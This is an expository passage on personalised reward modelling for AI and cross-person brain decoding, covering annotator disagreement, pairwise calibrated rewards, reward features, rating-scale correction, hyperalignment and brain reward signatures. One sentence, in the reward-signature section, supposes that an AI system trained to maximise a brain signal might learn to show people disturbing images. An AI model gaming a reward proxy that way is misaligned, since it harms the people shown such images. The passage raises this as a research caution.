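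The same formula applies when one person answers twice. The 74% repeat agreement on strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies that a model with perfect knowledge of each person would score between 74% and 85%. The paper's own reward model, which receives personal information about the user, correctly predicted 72.8% of strong-preference choices by people who were absent from the training data. This may be close to the limit, but it is hard to say how close because the estimate rests on only 46 repeated comparisons.

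The size of the majority is an unreliable measure of agreement when few people label each pair, because small panels produce majorities by luck. If three people tossed coins, the larger side would have 75% of the votes on average, and with four people it would have 69%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the majority side averaged 63% of annotators in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. HelpSteer2 has an average of 3.5 annotators per pair, so its 74% is hardly evidence of agreement. MultiPref's 63% is even lower than four coin tosses would give, probably because of how the researchers counted ties. The Reddit dataset has seven or eight annotators per pair, for which coin tosses would give about 65%, so its 84% reflects real agreement.

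None of these calculations are possible with a dataset such as PRISM, in which people judge only answers to their own prompts, because no second person judges the same pair and no one judges a pair twice.

### What vote shares leave open

Agreement between people puts a limit on a single reward model, but it does not show how much a personal model could add. Three quite different populations would all give A 66% of the votes:

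| Population | Best single model | Best model that knows the person | Two people disagree | One person changes answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.66 | 66% | 66% | 45% | 45% |
| 70% choose A with probability 0.9, 30% with probability 0.1 | 66% | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| 66% always choose A, 34% always choose B | 66% | 100% | 45% | 0% |

Only the last column, which requires asking people twice, can tell a developer which personal limit applies. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes reveal the average preference and nothing about how much of the disagreement lasts. They also derive how repeated answers fill the gap:

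rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person changes answer = 2 × Var(z)

In the middle row, the two rates are 44.9% and 18%, and their difference, 26.9 points, is exactly twice the variance of z. The equation also holds for averages over many response pairs, so a developer could estimate lasting disagreement from a few hundred repeats spread across a dataset.

The result assumes that a person's two answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, while someone whose views have changed will seem noisier. The result also can't separate real disagreement from lasting differences in how people answer. Saravanan and colleagues note that a stable difference between annotators may reflect their values, or only that they understood the instructions differently. A vote may also hide indifference, since people with no preference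 still have to choose. Letting them abstain would show how common indifference is.

Votes also fail to show how much people care. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups and three lengths of summary:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
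| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Each number measures how much a group values a summary. Medium has the lowest average but narrowly wins the most votes, because two of the three groups slightly prefer it to each alternative. Standard training on anonymous votes would rank it first. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average value from such votes. With linked pairs of answers from the same person, a method can estimate how much values vary between people, even if the answers are about different prompts.

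Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict both an average score for a response and how widely its scores vary. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone don't determine the scale. They prove that two extra labels per response, showing whether it clears a low bar and a high bar, are enough to determine it. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The estimated spread combines lasting disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's answers, so separating the two still requires asking the same people twice.

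### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues accept that they cannot infer the mix of preferences from votes and try only to reproduce the votes. They train several reward models and give them weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

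A fairly small set of reward models can be enough to approximate how annotators' votes split. If researchers knew the exact preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators and weighted them equally, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, equivalent to being off by about 10 percentage points. Nobody has those exact preferences, so Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time and train each on the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four models came closer to the vote shares on new prompts than any single model that always sides with the majority could.

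That standard is easy to beat, because a model that always picks A in the example above treats a 66% share as 100%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict 66% directly from the difference between two scores. A stronger argument for using several reward models is that training on them can produce several AI systems with different priorities, whereas training on one pushes a system towards whatever scores highest. Halpern and colleagues held out prompts but not annotators, so their results don't show how well the method would match the votes of new people.

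Calibrated sets can also match the same votes while representing different people. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if the two rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B. But B is the favourite of half the people in the second population and of nobody in the first.

The method also assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference, so it treats inconsistency within one person as disagreement between people. If everyone prefers A but chooses B 34% of the time, a calibrated set will give 34% of its weight to reward models that score B above A, even though nobody in the population prefers B.

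## Adapting a shared model to a new person

Brain researchers and reward-model developers use much the same method to adapt a model to a new person. They train most of the model on data from many people, freeze that part, and fit the rest to a small amount of data from the new person. The frozen part should represent what people have in common, and the fitted part represents how this person differs. How well this works depends on which differences the fitted part can represent.

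### Rotating one brain onto another

*A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced hyperalignment, the best-known version for brain scans. It treats a person's brain activity at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. During a film, the point traces a path. Two people watching the same film should trace paths of similar shape, but the paths will point in different directions because each brain spreads the same information over different voxels.

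Let X be a table of one person's responses, with a row for each time point and a column for each voxel, and let M be a reference table of the same size. Hyperalignment looks for the matrix R that minimises

||XR − M||²

which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries of XR and M. R has to be orthogonal, meaning that it can rotate or reflect the points but cannot change the distances between them. The total size of XR is therefore the same for every R, and the expression expands to

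||XR − M||² = ||X||² + ||M||² − 2 × (sum of the products of matching entries of XR and M)

Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that makes this sum of products largest. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, factorises XᵀM into UΣVᵀ and gives the best R directly as R = UVᵀ.

In the example from the section on brain decoders, two neighbouring voxels respond to faces and buildings in opposite order in two people. The best R swaps the two columns, so a decoder trained on the first person then works on the second. With hundreds of voxels, each dimension of the shared space is a mixture of many voxels.

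Haxby and colleagues built their shared space as follows:

1. Scan 21 people while they watch *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, which gives 2,205 time points per person. Select 500 voxels in each hemisphere from the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that responds to faces and objects.
2. Rotate the second person's responses to match the first person's, and average the two. Rotate the third person's to match that average, and continue until everyone is included.
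3. Rotate everyone again to match the average from the first round, then recompute the average. This is M.
4. Calculate a final R for each person against M.
5. Apply each person's R to scans from a different experiment. Train a classifier on everyone except one person and test it on that person.

Ten of the participants had also looked at pictures of seven kinds of faces and objects, and the other 11 had looked at pictures of six animal species. For a third test, the researchers calculated R from one half of the film, then tried to identify 18-second segments of the other half from among more than 1,000 candidates.

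| Test | Guessing | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Classifier trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | Under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | Not possible |
| Faces and objects | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, a classifier trained on other people did as well as one trained on the person being tested. The comparison slightly favours hyperalignment, because the shared classifier learned from nine or ten people's scans and the personal one from only one person's. Each test subject's film responses had also contributed to M, so the subjects were not entirely new, although one person in 21 can't have much influence on an average.

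The fitted part is large in this case. Each person needs an orthogonal matrix for each hemisphere, and a matrix for 500 voxels has 124,750 free parameters. Fitting so many is possible because every time point in the film supplies 500 measurements per hemisphere. The shared part was much simpler, and Haxby and colleagues could reduce its 1,000 dimensions to 35 with almost no loss of accuracy.

### The choice of shared stimuli

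Hyperalignment can use any stimuli that everyone has seen, but the choice makes a big difference. Haxby and colleagues repeated the procedure with the pictures instead of the film. Accuracy at recognising the same kinds of picture in new scans was as high or higher, rising from 68.0% to 76.2% for animal species.

Accuracy on film segments fell from 65.8% to 17.6% for the people aligned using faces and objects, and from 74.9% to 28.3% for those aligned using animals. The two lower scores average about 23%, below the 32% from anatomical alignment. An alignment based on a narrow set of stimuli can therefore be worse than no functional alignment, and a test restricted to those stimuli would not reveal the problem.

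The researchers removed from the film every moment in which a monkey, dog, insect or bird appeared, along with the following 30 seconds, and recalculated the shared space. Accuracy on the animal pictures hardly changed, at 67.1% compared with 67.6%. The variety of responses that the stimuli produce therefore seems to matter, and the film did not work simply because it contained the right objects.

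The data used to fit R also have to be separate from the test data, or the rotation can fit the noise in the test scans. In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, participants watched a nature documentary in four runs, and the researchers calculated the rotations from three runs and applied them to the fourth.

### Moving a language decoder between people

The language decoder described earlier, which turns scans of a person listening to a story into text, did badly when researchers trained it only on other people. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, tried adapting it to the new person instead. Each of their three participants took a turn as the new person, with the other two as references. Each reference participant had a decoder trained on 10 hours of stories.

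All three had also listened to the same stories and watched the same silent films. From these shared stimuli, a regression learned to predict each voxel in a reference brain from a weighted sum of the new person's voxels. This is more flexible than hyperalignment, because the weights can stretch and shrink the responses as well as rotate them. (*Through their eyes*, a study of image decoding, describes a compromise, a rotation multiplied by one overall scale factor.)

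In the test, the new person listened to a story that the researchers had not used for training or alignment. The regression converted the scan into the activity that a reference brain would have produced, and the reference person's decoder turned that into text. The table shows how closely the text matched the meaning of the story, in standard deviations above chance:

| Decoder | Data from the new person | Score |
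|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same person | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Trained on two other people | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
| Trained on two other people | 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 |

The scores are measured in units of the spread that chance would produce, so a score of 9.2 does not mean that the adapted decoder got 60% as many words right. But the adapted decoders clearly recovered some of the meaning. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from a decoder aligned with films. A storyteller who disliked her job said "I'm a waitress at an ice cream parlor", and the decoder produced "I was at a job I thought was boring".

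As a control, Tang and Huth trained a decoder from scratch on the same small amount of data from the new person. The adapted decoder beat it at every amount they tried, from 8 to 128 minutes of stories and from 8 to 64 minutes of films. The other people's scans must therefore have contributed something that the new person's data alone could not. The study had only three participants, so the size of the advantage could be quite different in other people.

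*Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Huth and Tang, 2025) also simulated damage to the new person's brain by excluding regions before the alignment, and found that the decoder did not depend on any single region. This is relevant to people who have lost language after a stroke. Many of them struggle to follow stories but may still be able to watch silent films.

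*AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), a university announcement, reports that training now takes one hour, down from 16 hours originally. However, the 2024 scores suggest that a decoder adapted in about an hour is still much less accurate than one trained on many hours of data from the same person.

Alignment with films also weakens a protection for mental privacy. A person still has to cooperate by lying in a scanner and watching the films but, as Tang and Huth point out, someone who agrees to watch silent cartoons may not realise that the scans can be used to decode language.

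Image decoders can adapt in a similar way. In 2024, Scotti and colleagues released MindEye2, which was trained on scans from seven people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and needed about an hour of scans from the eighth to adapt to that person.

### Encoding models for new people

*Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (2026) applies the method to encoding models, the closest counterpart of reward models. Two fitted tables multiply to give the prediction:

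predicted activity = stimulus features × β × γ

β comes from the reference people and shows how each of their voxels responds to each feature. γ comes from the shared stimuli and shows how to build each of the new person's voxels out of reference voxels.

The study had four participants and used word meanings as its features. To check the adapted model, Tang and Huth used it to predict which 20 of 10,470 words would activate each voxel most. They compared these with the top 20 from a model trained on five hours of the new person's own data. More than 10% of the words matched, compared with 0.19% by chance. Counting only exact matches can understate how similar the lists are, because many words have close synonyms. The adapted model also predicted responses to a new story better than a model trained on the same amount of the new person's data, even when that amount was over three hours.

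Adding more reference participants helped too, although most of the gain came from adding the second. Jalouzot and colleagues recommend scanning each participant for many hours rather than scanning more participants. Adaptation makes that advice easier to follow, because data from a few intensively scanned participants can be used to train the shared part of the model for people who can only manage a short scan.

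### Reward features

Barreto and colleagues propose a reward model with the same division into shared and personal parts:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h = Σ φ_i(x, y) × w_h,i

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, called reward features, that describe the response. A language model computes them, and they are the same for everyone. The list w_h contains one weight per feature and shows how much person h values each. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

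P(h prefers A to B) = sigmoid((φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)) · w_h)

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 1 for warmth, and response B scores 1 and 3, so the difference is (1, −2). For someone with weights (1, 0.2), the weighted total is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the model predicts that they will choose A 65% of the time. For someone with weights (0.2, 1), the total is 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, and the predicted chance of choosing A is 14%.

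During training, the model learns the features and every annotator's weights together. Nobody has to name the features or explain their preferences, but the data must record which annotator made each choice. For a new person, the features stay frozen and only that person's weights, w_h, are fitted. Each comparison is now a fixed list of feature differences and a choice, so the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. This problem is convex, so a simple search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

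The search changes the weights after each comparison by an amount proportional to

(choice − predicted probability) × (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B))

where the choice is 1 for A and 0 for B. If all weights start at zero, the predicted probability is 0.5. When the new person chooses A in the example above, the weights move in the direction (0.5, −1). One choice can't show whether this person likes detail or dislikes warmth. A second pair that differs only in warmth would help to settle it, so the choice of comparisons matters here as the choice of film did in hyperalignment. Barreto and colleagues credit Shenfeld and colleagues, who independently proposed the same design, with an efficient way to select these comparisons.

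LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), by Bose and colleagues (2025), also has this design, according to Barreto and colleagues. How much each person values each response can be written as a huge table, with a row for every person and a column for every response. If the formula holds with 32 features, 32 numbers per person and 32 per response are enough to rebuild the whole table, which is what makes it low-rank. Haxby's 35 shared dimensions simplify brain responses in a similar way.

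### How many annotators the shared part needs

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how misleading the training data can be. Suppose m annotators each make n comparisons, and the training penalty is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any given model, the average penalty on these data differs from the average in the whole population by at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm × (W/n + B))]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). W is the average variance of the penalty within one annotator's comparisons, and B is the variance between annotators' average penalties. As with the precision of a test score, more comparisons per annotator reduce W/n but leave B unchanged. A second bound, for the model that training selects, depends on m and n in the same way and also grows with the range of models that training can choose from.

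With 10,000 comparisons in total, W = 0.05, B = 0.005 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.14 for 20 annotators, 0.022 for 200, and 0.006 for 10,000 annotators who make one comparison each.

Barreto and colleagues conclude that one comparison per annotator is ideal in theory but accept that it may not be practical. A more basic problem for learning reward features is that a single choice can't show which preferences go together in one person and leaves no data for testing that person's weights. A developer who wants an adaptable model needs many annotators who each make at least a few dozen comparisons.

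### Tests with simulated annotators

Barreto and colleagues simulated annotators so that they could control how many there were and how much they disagreed. They started with 60,829 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and calculated 13 features of each response, including its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated annotator either liked or disliked each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different annotators, and always chose the response with the higher total. The reward model did not receive the 13 features and had to learn its own.

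The next test used 500 simulated people who were not in the training data. After ten comparisons from each person, a model with 32 reward features predicted about 70% of their choices on new prompts. Accuracy rose with the number of annotators in training, and rose slightly with the number of comparisons from the new person.

Other ways of using the same ten comparisons did worse. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without annotator identifiers, to the new person was no better than leaving the model alone, probably because opposite preferences cancel out in pooled data. If half of the annotators like long answers and half dislike them, training does little to make an ordinary reward model represent length, and refitting the last layer can't add that feature later. Two general language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the ten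 examples. Both date from 2024, and newer models may be better at inferring preferences from examples.

These results show that the method works when its central assumption is true. Every simulated person's taste was a weighted sum of the same 13 features, with no inconsistency, and the new people had new combinations of familiar likes and dislikes. Real people may care about things that no annotator in the training data cared about.

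A second, somewhat more realistic experiment used publicly available reward models trained on real people's judgements as annotators, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three annotators disagreed with the majority. They held out one annotator at a time and adapted to it with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Each simulated annotator represents an average over many people, so the experiment still doesn't show how well the method would adapt to one real person.

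### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Some annotators differ mainly in how they express their opinions. One person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80. *PEBS* fits two numbers per person to correct for this:

rating = α × reward + β

β is high for generous raters, and α is high for people who spread their ratings widely. With few ratings, estimates of α and β are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the population average:

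final estimate = ω × (person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (population average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is how much the true values vary between people, and V is the error variance of this person's estimate. Suppose the average α is 10, τ² is 4, and someone's first few ratings suggest an α of 16 with an error variance of 12. Then ω is 0.25 and the final estimate is 11.5. If more ratings give the same value with an error variance of 1, ω rises to 0.8 and the final estimate to 14.8. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

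On PRISM, where 1,394 people had rated responses from 0 to 100, the typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Correcting only β, which reflects how generously a person rates, reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only α reduced it by 0.74%. Age, education and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences between people, so the correction needs each person's own ratings.

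The method needs at least five ratings per person to improve on the population average. With about three, it makes predictions slightly worse. Without shrinkage, a person's own estimates need about 20 ratings to match the population average. Even with all the available ratings, predictions got worse for 28% of people. The paper warns that shrinkage may hurt minorities in particular, because it pulls unusual people towards the average when they have given few ratings.

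The reward model had already trained on about four in five of the participants, so the test also didn't measure how well it predicts new people's preferences. It predicted 68.3% of the participants' preferences, compared with the 64% mentioned earlier for new people. The overlap in participants probably explains part of the difference, though the test pairs also differed.

Calibration left the 68.3% unchanged because multiplying every reward by a positive α and adding β preserves their order. The model still ranks responses the same way for everyone. It can predict that a harsh rater will give both answers low scores, but not that this rater prefers the second answer when most people prefer the first.

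### Preferences that adaptation cannot reach

The methods correct different things, and they need very different amounts of data:

| Method | Fitted to the new person | Data from that person | Difference it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperalignment | A rotation of the voxels | A feature film | The same information spread over different voxels |
| Tang and Huth's regression | Weights between two people's voxels | 70 minutes of stories or films | The same, plus differences in signal strength |
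| Reward features | One weight per feature | 10–50 comparisons | Different priorities among shared features |
| PEBS | α and β | At least five ratings | Different use of the rating scale |

Hyperalignment and PEBS correct for differences in how people encode the same content. Reward features go further because their weights can represent real disagreement about how much to value detail or warmth. But adapting to a new person can only recombine what the shared part of the model already contains.

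Fitting new weights for a user cannot capture a preference that the shared reward features miss. Suppose a new user wants answers that cite religious texts, and no annotator in training cared about this. The model may then give responses A and B identical features even though only A contains such citations. The difference φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is then zero, and so is its product with any weights, so the model will predict a 50% chance that the user prefers A, however many comparisons the user makes. To fix this, a developer has to retrain the features on data from people who have that preference.

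The failure can also be harder to notice. If the responses with religious citations are longer in the adaptation data, the regression will learn that this user likes long answers and will recommend them even without citations. Similarly, when Haxby and colleagues aligned brains using a narrow set of pictures, the fit was good for similar items and misleading for others.

Brain models have a similar but less strict limit. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes the reference people's responses as basis functions, which the model combines to construct the new person's responses. A weighted sum of 10,000 voxels from each of three reference people could fit almost any response, but the regression penalises large weights, so it poorly reproduces responses that the reference brains barely show. For this reason, Tang and Huth recommend a large and diverse set of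 reference people. Their four participants were healthy adults aged 22 to 38.

To look for missing features, a developer can collect a few hundred comparisons from some new people and track accuracy as the model adapts to more of these comparisons. If accuracy levels off well below the rate at which those people repeat their own choices, the shared features probably leave out something those people care about.

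### Scores before and after adaptation

A score after adaptation shows how well a model can learn about a person, not how well it works zero-shot. Barreto and colleagues call their result on held-out users "inter-user generalisation", which is easy to mistake for a zero-shot score, but the model had already received at least ten comparisons from each of those users.

A model can score well on a new person after adaptation even if its zero-shot score is no better than guessing. In the most divided version of their simulation, each annotator likes each feature with a probability of one half. For every annotator, one with the opposite preferences is equally likely, so each pair of responses splits the population evenly, and no model can beat 50% on a new person without that person's data. After adaptation, models with at least 32 features did almost as well in this population as in populations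 where people mostly agreed.

A developer can report performance with and without adaptation by testing on the same new people and prompts after 0, 5, 10 and 30 comparisons from each person. The comparisons used for adaptation should come from prompts not used in the test, and preferably from different conversations, so that they don't leak information about the test. The developer can also fit a model to the same comparisons without the shared part, like Tang and Huth's control, to measure how much the other people's data contribute.

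Which score matters more depends on how the developer uses the reward model. A service that asks each user for 30 comparisons can rely on the adapted score. If the developer uses one reward model to train a single AI system for everyone, the zero-shot score is the relevant one, because no individual user's weights enter the training.

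## Brain-based models of reward and value tested across people

Most of the brain decoders described so far predict a picture or a text, but others predict reward or value, such as whether someone has just won money or how pleasant they find a taste. The outputs of these reward and value decoders are closer to a reward model's score than those of any other brain model, and some researchers have proposed using such signals to train AI. Several of these decoders also work zero-shot.

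### How a reward signature works

A brain signature is a single set of voxel weights that researchers intend to use on everyone, once software has fitted the scans to a standard brain template. The score for a scan is a weighted sum:

score = Σ w(v) × activity(v) + constant

*A neural signature of reward* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used Human Connectome Project scans of 490 people playing a card game. Players guessed whether a hidden card was above or below 5, winning $1 for a correct guess and losing $0.50 for a wrong one. The researchers averaged each person's activity into one map for winning and one for losing, trained a linear classifier on the maps of 392 people, and tested it on the other 98.

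In a forced-choice test, the program scored how closely each of a new person's two maps matched the signature and labelled the closer one as the win. It was right for 99% of the new people. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, only the difference between the two scores matters, so the test still works if one person's signals are stronger than another's. But the test needs two maps from the same person and assumes that exactly one is a win, so it doesn't show how well the signature would label a single map.

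Chang and colleagues report data from 21 studies with 2,691 people. They trained the signature on only one of those studies and used the others as tests. The 99% figure is for new people playing the same game used in training, which for a reward model corresponds to new annotators on familiar prompts.

The signature is far more consistent across people than the activity in any one part of the brain. In the project's original analysis of the card game, no region passed even a lenient threshold in half of the participants. *Effects of working memory and reward reactivity on externalizing behaviors* (2026), which used a different game, found no point on the cortex where more than 10% of participants responded clearly to feedback about rewards. A weighted sum over the whole brain can still be reliable, because many weak signals add up while much of their noise cancels out.

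### New people on new tasks

Chang and colleagues then applied the same weights to other studies, without refitting them:

| Comparison | People | Share in the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Cue for a possible reward and a neutral cue | 29 | 100% |
| The same comparison at another laboratory | 70 | About 85% |
| Success and failure in that second study | 70 | 94% |
| Winning and losing money shared with a partner | 20 | 90% |
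| Cashing in a virtual balloon and bursting it | 124 | 77% |
| Picture of a milkshake and picture of water | 160 | 67% |
| Taste of a milkshake and a tasteless liquid | 160 | 48% |

The signature transferred well to other games with money but failed on the taste of milkshake. Chang and colleagues suspect that weights in the sensory areas interfered, since the card game was entirely visual. They also trained a sparse version, restricted to the 3% of voxels that previous studies most often link to reward. It was somewhat more accurate on milkshake, at 65%, but only 81% accurate on the card game.

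Speer, Keysers and colleagues (2022), in *A multivariate brain signature for reward*, trained a separate signature on 39 people. In their game, a cue showed what was at stake, and the player then had to press a button while a white square was briefly on screen. Pressing in time won €5 on some trials and avoided losing €5 on others, and neutral trials involved no money.

Large wins and large losses both attract attention, so a decoder could mistake one for the other. To reduce this risk, Speer and colleagues compared each voxel's activity with two codes. The first coded wins as 1, neutral trials as 0 and losses as −1. The second coded both wins and losses as 1 and neutral trials as 0, so it measured only how much was at stake. They kept the voxels that followed the first code more closely than the second, then trained a regression to predict the amount won or lost from those voxels.

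They tested the signature by forced choice on left-out people from the same study, on 12 people who played a similar game elsewhere, and on 1,084 people who played the Connectome Project's card game:

| Comparison | Same game | Similar game | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win and loss | 92% | 92% | 73% |
| Neutral and loss | 95% | 100% | 63% |
| Win and neutral | 67% | 58% | 53% |

On the card game, Speer's signature scored 73% and Chang's scored 99%, both on new people from the same project. But Chang's team had trained on that game, and with ten times as many people as Speer's, so the 99% doesn't measure how accurately a signature recognises reward in general. The comparison can't show which of the two advantages mattered more.

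### What else the signatures respond to

The result in the last row of the table is surprisingly weak for a signature of reward, possibly because of how Speer and colleagues built their maps. For the win and neutral maps, they subtracted activity after a failed button press from activity after a successful one. For the loss map, they subtracted activity after a success from activity after a failure, because failure costs the player money.

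A decoder that detected only successful button presses, not money, would therefore separate both wins and neutral trials from losses almost perfectly, but it couldn't separate wins from neutral trials. The signature's results in the two button-pressing games were close to this pattern. The signature also detected success in 92% of people when the only prize was avoiding a disgusting picture. Success may be rewarding in itself, as Chang and colleagues suggest when they count finding out that you were right as a reward. If so, the signature measures something much broader than the amount of money won.

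Chang's results have similar problems. In the card game, a green arrow pointing up marked a win and a red arrow pointing down marked a loss, so activity in the visual cortex could help to tell them apart. The sparse signature, which excluded most visual areas, was right for about 18 fewer of the 98 people than the full signature. Chang and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but a paired comparison shows it is very unlikely to be due to chance, because there could be at most one person for whom the sparse signature was right and the full one wrong. In the study with 100% accuracy, participants had memorised the neutral pictures but had never seen the reward pictures, so the signature might have been responding partly to novelty.

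To check that a signature is specific to reward, researchers apply it to comparisons that have nothing to do with reward, where it should score about 50%. Chang's signature scored 54% for strong and weak pain, 49% for risky and safe balloons, and 10% for stories and arithmetic. The 10% means that arithmetic matched the signature better than stories did in 90% of 482 people. Chang and colleagues count this as a failure to discriminate and therefore as evidence of specificity, but a signature with no connection to either task would not favour arithmetic so consistently. An easy memory task also matched the signature better than a hard one in 72% of people.

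More worryingly, unpleasant pictures matched Chang's signature better than neutral pictures did in 67% of 93 people, although this did not happen with the sparse version. Speer and colleagues report that their signature did not distinguish disgusting pictures from neutral ones, but the disgusting pictures scored higher in about two thirds of people. This check used only the 39 people whose scans had trained the signature. The version of the article published in 2023 adds that both positive and negative facial expressions raise the signature's score, and connects this with morbid curiosity. An AI system trained to maximise such a score might learn to show people disturbing images.

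### Winning money and feeling pleasure

A brain signature trained on money can also fail to detect pleasure. In *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023) trained a signature of pleasure on ten studies with 224 people, covering music, food, erotic images, money and social scenes. For contrast, they included 18 studies of pain, negative emotions and mentally demanding tasks. Training on several kinds of pleasure makes the model less likely to rely on features of any one task, such as the colour of an arrow.

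They then tested it on four new studies, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The signature scored 0.80 at telling pleasant drinks from neutral ones and 0.82 at telling funny cartoon captions from plain ones. It scored only 0.68 for monetary gains and losses, which could have been chance with 26 people. A signature that other researchers had trained on monetary wins and losses scored 0.85 for gains and losses but did not reliably respond to the drinks or the humour. The samples were small, with only 13 people in the drinks study, but the contrast is what you would expect if the two signatures measure different things.

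Drug data support the same conclusion. Naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, reduced both the pleasure people reported from erotic images and the pleasure signature's response to them. It had no clear effect on either measure for money. Kragel and colleagues conclude that monetary games may mostly capture learning and action rather than enjoyment. Anyone using a brain signal as a reward for AI would have to choose between these, and calling a signal a "reward signature" doesn't establish which is better.

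### A shared code for pleasantness

All these tests compare outcomes that nearly everyone ranks the same way. *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues, 2014) instead used each person's own ratings. Sixteen people looked at 128 pictures and rated how positive and how negative each one made them feel. The researchers focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that earlier work had linked to value.

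The average activity there was of little use. About three quarters of the voxels that responded to pleasantness became more active for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The information was in the pattern across voxels, so the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. For each person, compare the activity patterns for every pair of pictures and record how similar they are.
2. Group the pictures by that person's ratings, giving a table of how similar the patterns are at different levels of pleasantness.
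3. Average the tables of the other 15 people.
4. Use that average to identify which level of pleasantness a pattern in the remaining person's table represents, choosing between two levels at a time.

This procedure doesn't require matching voxels between brains, because each table only compares responses within one person. It identified the right level of pleasantness 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar method, applied to activity in the ventral temporal cortex, was 80.1% accurate at identifying which picture a person was looking at.

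The result for pleasantness is small but very unlikely to be chance, since its standard error was 0.9 points. It also held between vision and taste. In the same session, participants tasted sweet, sour, bitter and salty liquids. Other people's responses to pictures predicted a person's responses to tastes with 54.2% accuracy, and their responses to tastes predicted the person's responses to pictures with 54.6% accuracy. Pictures and tastes share no visible features, so this is good evidence that different brains represent pleasantness in a partly similar way.

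In the press release, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Study Cracks How the Brain Processes Emotions*, one of the researchers says that our brains "use a standard code to speak the same emotional language". An accuracy of 55.6% is weak support for a standard code. People's codes might be more similar than the score suggests if the scans were noisy, or people may represent pleasantness quite differently. Researchers would need a noise ceiling for this test to tell these explanations apart.

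### Why preferences are harder to predict than wins

Suppose a signature's score is on average 1 after a win and −1 after a loss, and the noise in a single event has a standard deviation of 3.5. If researchers average n events of each kind, the chance that the win gets the higher score is

Φ(difference / (3.5 × √(2/n)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Now suppose that someone slightly prefers one snack to another, and the true difference in the scores is 0.2 instead of 2. The formula gives these accuracies:

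| Comparison | One event of each kind | Average of 32 events of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Win and loss | 66% | 99% |
| Slightly preferred snack and the other snack | 52% | 59% |

The 99% therefore depends on a large difference in value and on averaging away most of the noise. A reward model for chatbots usually has to choose between two reasonable answers that a person has read once each, which is closer to the 52% case.

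The results also weaken as the difference in reward shrinks. Speer's signature ranked a $5 win above a $1 win in 7 of 12 people (58%), which could easily be chance. Individual scores are also unstable. In the card game, the correlation between a person's responses in two runs was only 0.24. A forced-choice test can still work if wins usually score above losses, but scores this unstable can't support a study of how people differ from one another.

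Whether people agree on which option is better also matters. Everyone would rather win $1 than lose $0.50, so a decoder can learn the right order from other people. But people differ in which of two snacks they prefer, so to predict a new person's choice, the decoder has to detect how much that person values each snack, not just recognise the snacks.

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel recorded people's brain responses while they looked at snack foods without choosing, then used those responses to predict choices. The method worked well enough on new foods and new groups of people that the researchers called it feasible. However, predicting how often a group chooses a food is easier than predicting one person's choice, because individual differences partly average out.

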